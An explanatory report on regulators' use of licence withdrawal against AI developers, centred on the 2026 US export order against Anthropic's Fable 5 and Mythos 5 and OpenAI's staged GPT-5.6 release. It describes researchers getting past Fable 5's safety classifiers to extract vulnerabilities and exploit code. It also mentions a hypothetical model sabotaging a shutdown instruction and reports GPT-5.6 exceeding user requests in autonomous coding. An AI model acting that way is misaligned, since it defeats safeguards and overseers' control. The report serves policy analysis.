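# How regulators use the threat of licence withdrawal to change AI developers' safety practices

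## What licence withdrawal means for an AI developer

Most companies that build artificial intelligence hold no government licence to do so, but governments have still taken some of their products off the market. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ended public access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic by applying export controls to them. The Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the text of an executive order issued ten days earlier does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

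Licence withdrawal, in the broad sense used here, is an official act that removes, suspends or newly restricts a permission a firm needs to offer its product. The permission may be a certificate, such as a permit to run driverless cars, or the ordinary freedom to sell something that no official has yet restricted. A regulator that can stop a product can also ask for changes in return for leaving it alone, and if the firm agrees, the regulator does not have to stop the product. The threat must be credible, meaning that the firm expects the regulator to carry it out if the firm does not comply.

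### The terms, with two invented firms

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each sell a general-purpose chatbot. A regulator requires both to check before release whether their chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Both skip the check. The regulator suspends Alder's chatbot but leaves Birch's on sale.

If the suspension leads Alder to run the check before its next release, that is specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it. If Birch, a peer firm in the same industry and under the same regulator, reads about the suspension and starts checking too, that is general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on firms that did not receive it but learned of it. One can happen without the other, for example if Alder becomes more careful but Birch decides that the regulator was singling Alder out.

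The regulator has also engaged in selective enforcement, because it acted against Alder but not against Birch for comparable conduct. The term applies whatever the reason, whether a small staff or a grudge. Choosing not to use its power against Birch is forbearance. An exemption is a formal release, such as a published order that frees Birch from the rule or one that lets hospitals keep using Alder's chatbot during the suspension. Birch could show an exemption to its customers and perhaps to a court. Forbearance can end at any time, so Birch still has some reason to run the check.

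The regulator might spare Birch if hospitals rely on its chatbot and patients would suffer without it. This is a case of interdependence, the degree to which other firms, customers or public services would be harmed if one firm had to stop. The regulator might also spare Birch because of its political weight, which is a firm's power to make acting against it politically easier or harder, through lobbyists, allies or jobs in the right districts. Political weight may work against a firm in open conflict with officials, since they lose little by acting against an adversary.

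### Who can stop what

The table gives the main powers as they stood in December 2026. Regulators in Italy and California have already used theirs.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Transfer of a named item abroad, or to foreign nationals inside the US | A new licence requirement, which can reach one company by letter |
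| EU AI Act | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU data-protection law | National data-protection authorities | Processing of personal data, and so often the service itself | A temporary or permanent ban on the processing |
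| State vehicle permits | In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission | Driverless cars on public roads, or paid rides in them | Suspension or revocation of a permit |

Only the vehicle permits are licences in the everyday sense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how export licensing can apply even to a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations, and the list can include software. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national in the United States. The bureau can also send a company an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The bureau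 sent one to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022. Nvidia had no licence for the bureau to revoke, but the letter meant it now needed one to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

Export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may download and pass on, so a developer that keeps its model behind a paid service is more exposed to licence withdrawal than one that gives the model away.

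California and New York have chosen disclosure and fines instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers") to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest firm covered. A developer earns nothing from a withdrawn model until it returns, so licence withdrawal puts it under very different pressure from these laws, though bad publicity may narrow the difference.

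### Proposals for a formal licence

The idea of licensing frontier developers predates the recent orders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out two ways to enforce safety standards. Under the first, a supervisory authority would punish breaches after the fact. It would publicly name and fine offenders, to deter both them and other developers, and in the worst cases bar them from the market. The paper's example of a worst case is a company that keeps releasing models that greatly help cybercriminals, ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and causes billions of dollars in damage. Under the second, a developer would need a licence before wide deployment, and perhaps before training, and would keep it only while it could show compliance.

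Anderljung and colleagues largely assumed that a regulator could revoke licences, citing banking, where supervisors already have that power, and did not work out a procedure. They were also wary of their own licensing proposal, which they thought was justified only for the highest-risk activities. They feared that applying it to the models of 2023 would impose burdens for little gain, and warned that regulation can strengthen firms that already dominate the market.

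*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides licensing by stage. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A regulator could then intervene at several points, each affecting different third parties. Suspending a release licence would affect one model and its users, while suspending a data centre's licence could affect every developer that rents space in it.

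The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed a similar division with numerical thresholds: a training licence for models above 10^25 computing operations, a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence for products built on a licensed model. A board of experts could order dangerous models shut down. ControlAI set out no notice, hearing or timetable for suspending or revoking a licence, so a developer could not tell from the plan how to keep its licence once the board had doubts. In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

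Two U.S. House bills of July 2026 contain the most detailed provisions for licence withdrawal. One of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the outside organisations that assess the largest AI developers, rather than the developers themselves. It lists the findings that would oblige a Commerce Department official to revoke an assessor's licence. One is that a model the assessor verified has failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This finding would not require revocation if the assessor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act on it. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to report faults in writing.

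Developers would face emergency orders instead. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill ties such a risk to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but only after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

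Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. This requirement may matter more than the fine to a regulator who wants safer conduct, because a developer cannot knowingly work to meet unstated conditions.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that states a different ground, such as foreign access to a worrying but not imminently dangerous model, might well fall outside that clause. The bill would also displace state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws it targets. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill was still in committee in mid-September, and its sponsor,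 Rep. Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could use it only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, without warning the company first. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days of silence from the Secretary would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day, and the order would have no expiry date. Officials who write the rules on shutdown capability would have to consider whether a shutdown could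 disrupt critical infrastructure.

The difference in timing affects deterrence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose a model because of what the model might do, so careful testing and reporting might prevent an order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same care helps only by making an incident less likely.

### Singling out one firm under US law

Alder normally cannot defend itself by arguing that Birch did the same thing and went unpunished. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to delay a price-discrimination order against a maker of car parts until the Federal Trade Commission had dealt with its competitors. The justices reasoned that the Commission knows its industry and has to ration its money and staff, so courts should disturb its choice only for a patent abuse of discretion. The Court followed this reasoning in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967) but added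 that the Commission may not arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry.

A firm can also challenge a licensing decision under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one" on the claim that the village had no rational basis for treating her differently. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think such a claim would very probably fail against the refusal or termination of an AI licence. They still advise regulators to document a developer's noncompliance, so that there is a recorded reason for treating it more harshly than others.

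Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, requires an agency to give a licensee written notice of the conduct at issue and a chance to demonstrate or achieve compliance before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The agency may skip both steps if the licensee acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Both exceptions could matter a lot for AI, where officials will often cite public safety.

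Mark and Scher expect courts to find that the constitutional right to due process also requires a hearing before an AI licence ends, except in an emergency. They draw on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. For the emergency exception, they cite a 1908 case in which the Court let Chicago seize spoiled food first and hear the owner later. They also suggest licences that lapse unless renewed, so that no developer gains an indefinite entitlement. Expiry dates would help the government less than they seem to, because section 558(c) keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

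These rules mostly do not apply to export orders. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export functions from section 558 and from the ordinary route to judicial review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A developer can still bring a due-process claim, but it has to show a legitimate entitlement, which is harder for a company that never held a licence. Such a company could argue that the money it has invested in a model already on sale gives it that entitlement.

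Officials may not retaliate against speech, even when they otherwise have the power to act. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's infractions if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Leniency can therefore be unlawful when an official trades it for someone's silence. Retaliation is hard to prove, however, because under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) the government wins if it shows that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

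Anthropic has already tested this limit in court. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, after it sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026).

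## The US export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from offering either model to foreign nationals without a licence, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had altered its safeguards and made promises about future models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

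### The launch and the order

Officials and Anthropic were already at odds over who could use Mythos. Anthropic announced the first version in April and limited it to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the list of users began with 12 companies and soon grew by about 40. The administration later approved another 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added roughly 50 more. One of the late additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

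The government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, apparently this one, and Anthropic did so. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says officials had threatened export controls over the matter, while a person close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat. If the White House version is right, the first threat was enough to make Anthropic comply without an order.

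On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. It gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyberattack capabilities, so none existed when Anthropic launched its new models a week after the order.

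Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would probably reach only harmless material.

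Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past the classifiers within days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and said that the hacking abilities of other labs' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

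At about 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and did not commit to withdrawing the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off every customer.

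### How an export rule stopped service to everyone

Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, the instrument the Bureau of Industry and Security used on Nvidia in 2022. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence to send either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

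He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in an analysis on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

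These grounds could affect a Canadian using a chatbot in Ohio only if the department treats the model as controlled technology and access to the model as a release of that technology. The second condition matters because the "deemed export" rule, which covers foreign nationals inside the United States, applies only when a company releases the technology to them. If both conditions hold, Anthropic exports Fable 5 whenever it lets a foreign national use it, even if the user and the computers are in the same American city.

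The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a control of this kind could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

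Lawyers have attacked the last step, from access to release, the most. A person who uses Fable 5 receives text, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on a server. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which, as Mayer Brown observed, suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

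Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access might leak the technology after all, through distillation. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison counts against the government, but perhaps less than it seems to, because recovering source code is slow and inefficient, whereas Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs extract its models' abilities through systematic questioning.

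Rozenshtein suggested instead that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology, which export rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would cover dangerous answers, but it would not obviously justify blocking a foreign user who wants help with a spreadsheet. To defend a complete ban on those grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the technical question the two sides were arguing about.

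Another problem with the second ground is that it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied worldwide. Four House members from both parties raised this in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act attaches to interim controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

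Opinions on the order's legal basis varied widely. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. In that case, Anthropic could lawfully have kept running the service it shut down.

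A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled whether the order was lawful. The order's weak legal basis therefore did little to reduce the pressure on Anthropic. A developer that expects to win in court still loses its product while it waits for a ruling, and it may face prosecution if it is wrong.

### Two accounts of the cause

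Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and believed it had proof. Officials were also baffled that Amodei, who had compared his company's technology to a nuclear bomb, would not switch it off to repair a known fault.

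People close to Anthropic gave a different account of the afternoon. They said officials set a 90-minute deadline, gave no details of the threat and did not plead with the company. They also said the government had known about the launch in advance and had not objected. Both sides agree that Amodei did not promise to pull the models. Officials said he asked for more time and information, which is broadly consistent with the claim that the company had received no details.

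Anthropic distinguished between a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a narrow one, which gets a model to do one particular thing it should have declined. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company classed Amazon's finding as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It said that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no universal jailbreak. It also argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

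Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders normally ask. She said the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

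An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not a national-security threat. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's tests, because the official was talking about what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was talking about the material that Amazon had got out of it. Someone could accept that this material was harmless and still worry that a small gap in the safeguards meant there were larger ones.

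On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this finding. It had an interest in the result and chose the outside expert, but it named the models it tested. The National Security Agency's assessment is not public, so the government's case may be stronger than it appears. But Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique and made some general commitments, which would be an odd response if it feared that the safeguards as a whole were unsound. The argument also had a drawback for Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* remarked that a company known for its warnings risked its moral standing once its defenders insisted that Fable was not unusually good at finding vulnerabilities in code.

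The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Concern about Chinese access would fit the military-intelligence ground much better than a fault in a consumer product does. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

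Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Sacks said the two matters were separate, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked them by celebrating the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company.

### How Anthropic got permission back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks stalled within two days. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

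Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, partly lifted the controls. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that there were more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The letter kept the controls on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

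This exemption went to the "trusted partners" whose loss of the model might harm other people, while ordinary Fable 5 customers had to wait. Officials gave less weight to interdependence with other countries. Gizmodo reported that Trump had already refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. The annex also gave officials control over who could use Mythos, the issue in dispute before the launch.

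A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments in the letter, which were to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

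The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming.

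Anthropic's published list of commitments is longer than the one in Sobhan's summary of the letter. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on misuse before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It created a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

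With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Such a scale could have shortened the argument in June, because the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad the finding was. According to Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. If officials adopted the scale, the June order would therefore look hard to justify by their own standard, which Anthropic helped draft.

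### Whether the order changed conduct, and whether it improved safety

Anthropic acted differently after the penalty. On 12 June, Amodei would not commit to withdrawing the models over a behaviour that the company considered harmless. By the end of the month, the company had trained a classifier to block that behaviour and accepted more customer complaints as a result. It still maintained that the behaviour was harmless, so it most likely made the change to get its models back. This is good evidence of specific deterrence, though only on the point that officials had complained about. Anthropic might have blocked the technique eventually anyway, since Amazon had reported it to the company directly and Anthropic routinely updates its classifiers.

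There is weaker evidence that the order led to the wider commitments. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mixture of that work and new proposals. Shortly before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. A developer hostile to testing would have had to change its practices more, and the case does not show whether an order would have made it do so.

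The government's final threat failed to make Anthropic comply, and the order followed. Anthropic may not have believed the threat, because no US government had applied export controls to a model in this way. The demand may also have been too close to the penalty. A threat gives a firm more reason to comply when complying would hurt it much less than the penalty, but Anthropic would lose both models whether it took them down voluntarily or the government forced it to. If Anthropic's account is correct, the company also lacked the details it needed to offer a fix instead.

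Once its models were offline, Anthropic was under severe pressure to settle, more because of its planned stock-market listing than its federal contracts. Those contracts made up under 1% of annual revenue, according to its later share prospectus, although Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company relied heavily on them. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which is difficult with a leading product off the market. A developer with no share sale coming up might have held out for longer or gone to court.

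There is much less evidence that anyone became safer. The 99% figure applies to one technique. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, the model that answers the blocked requests, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. An attacker could also use Kimi K2.7. Unless the National Security Agency saw non-public evidence, the new classifier hindered attackers very little and made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to programmers fixing their own software.

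The commitments could do more good, because early testing may catch a serious fault before the public has the model. But government testers had already examined Fable 5 before its release, and the administration allowed the launch. More access will help only if the testers find faults they missed the first time, or if officials and the developer agree beforehand which faults should delay a release.

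When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reconsider them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to his letter of 30 June, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, although that path was supposed to be voluntary.

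Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported in October. As long as the company believes that, it has a reason to keep its promises. It has less guidance on how to keep them, because the word "circumstances" could cover almost anything, including a change in its relations with the White House. Lutnick's first letter was no clearer, since it explained how to apply for a licence but not what was wrong with the models.

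## What other AI developers did after the order against Anthropic

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, its most capable model, in three versions named Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it let only about 20 companies use them. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July. OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July.

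If the June order had a general deterrent effect, it should appear first in the behaviour of other developers. OpenAI gave way to officials, but it had begun showing them GPT-5.6 before they acted against Anthropic, so the order can explain only part of what it did.

### GPT-5.6's staged release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities, and they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress.

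Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that group. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and Kundu, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, described case-by-case approval. Altman's complaint supports the reports of government approval. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

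On the same day, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Two weeks after the order, both companies could offer their strongest models only to customers officials had approved.

The preview lasted 13 days. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran additional tests during that time, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot. Complying was much less of a burden for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI only had to make new customers wait, while Anthropic had to cut off people who were already using Fable 5, which was offline for 19 days.

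OpenAI said it had agreed because a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that the company did not see the request as purely voluntary and thought refusing might delay the product further, probably because of how Anthropic had been treated. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* says that the June order "reverberated across the AI industry" and that OpenAI limited its model under pressure from the administration. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of the order, which he calls an implicit threat against all future frontier models. Neither account quotes anyone at OpenAI saying that the order influenced its decision.

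### Other reasons OpenAI might have agreed

By 26 June OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The previews therefore started in late May, before the order against Anthropic and probably before the executive order of 2 June.

AI developers had agreed to government testing before any of them had to withdraw a product. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed similar ones on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Some of these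 firms may have volunteered to avoid a requirement, since the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review before release.

The limits on customers are harder to explain without the June order against Anthropic. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit it to about 20 at launch. The executive order of 2 June does not explain these limits, since it only invited developers to give early access.

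A direct request explains it better. Kundu traces the request to concerns at two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials reportedly wanted the intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model. This explanation is compatible with deterrence, because in June OpenAI knew from the request what officials wanted and from the order against Anthropic what might happen if it refused.

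A harder problem is that officials had also learned from the Anthropic episode. They had seen Amazon's researchers get past the safeguards on one powerful model within days, and had found that they could take it off the market with a letter. OpenAI might have accepted the same limits in May if anyone had asked.

Outsiders can't separate the two effects with certainty because they don't know how OpenAI would have answered the same request had Anthropic's models stayed on sale. Judging by the timing, the order probably made OpenAI more willing to accept the customer limits but had little to do with its decision to consult. OpenAI, like Anthropic, also had a reason to avoid a public fight because it had filed confidentially to sell shares, although the New York Times reported on 25 June that it might wait until 2027.

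### Safeguards on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's protections became stricter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the protections on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. Classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and, in higher-risk cases, can pause it until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to break its own safeguards.

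Most of this work was probably under way by the time Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though it is hard to tell how much followed the order. OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" on testing and hardening, and it also had to train the models to refuse attackers and arrange tests by outside experts. The 700,000 hours do not prove an earlier start, because about 2,100 such chips running without a break could have used them up between 12 and 26 June.

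OpenAI aimed its automated attacks at universal jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic had lost its models over what it considered a narrow one. If OpenAI had drawn a technical lesson from that, it would probably have emphasised narrow faults, but the closest thing it described was a process for reproducing and fixing newly reported jailbreaks. The system card's introduction attributes the stricter blocking to caution about attackers who adapt, and doesn't credit any official. It also mentions an option to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which OpenAI may have borrowed from a competitor's product, since Fable 5 already had a similar arrangement at launch.

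Whether GPT-5.6 was safer than GPT-5.5 depends on the risk. The tenfold figure measures what the safeguards stop, and OpenAI acknowledged that they also obstruct harmless users. Without those safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. In tests of autonomous programming, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remained low. Officials had been worried about attackers misusing the model, and they cleared it with this other weakness still present.

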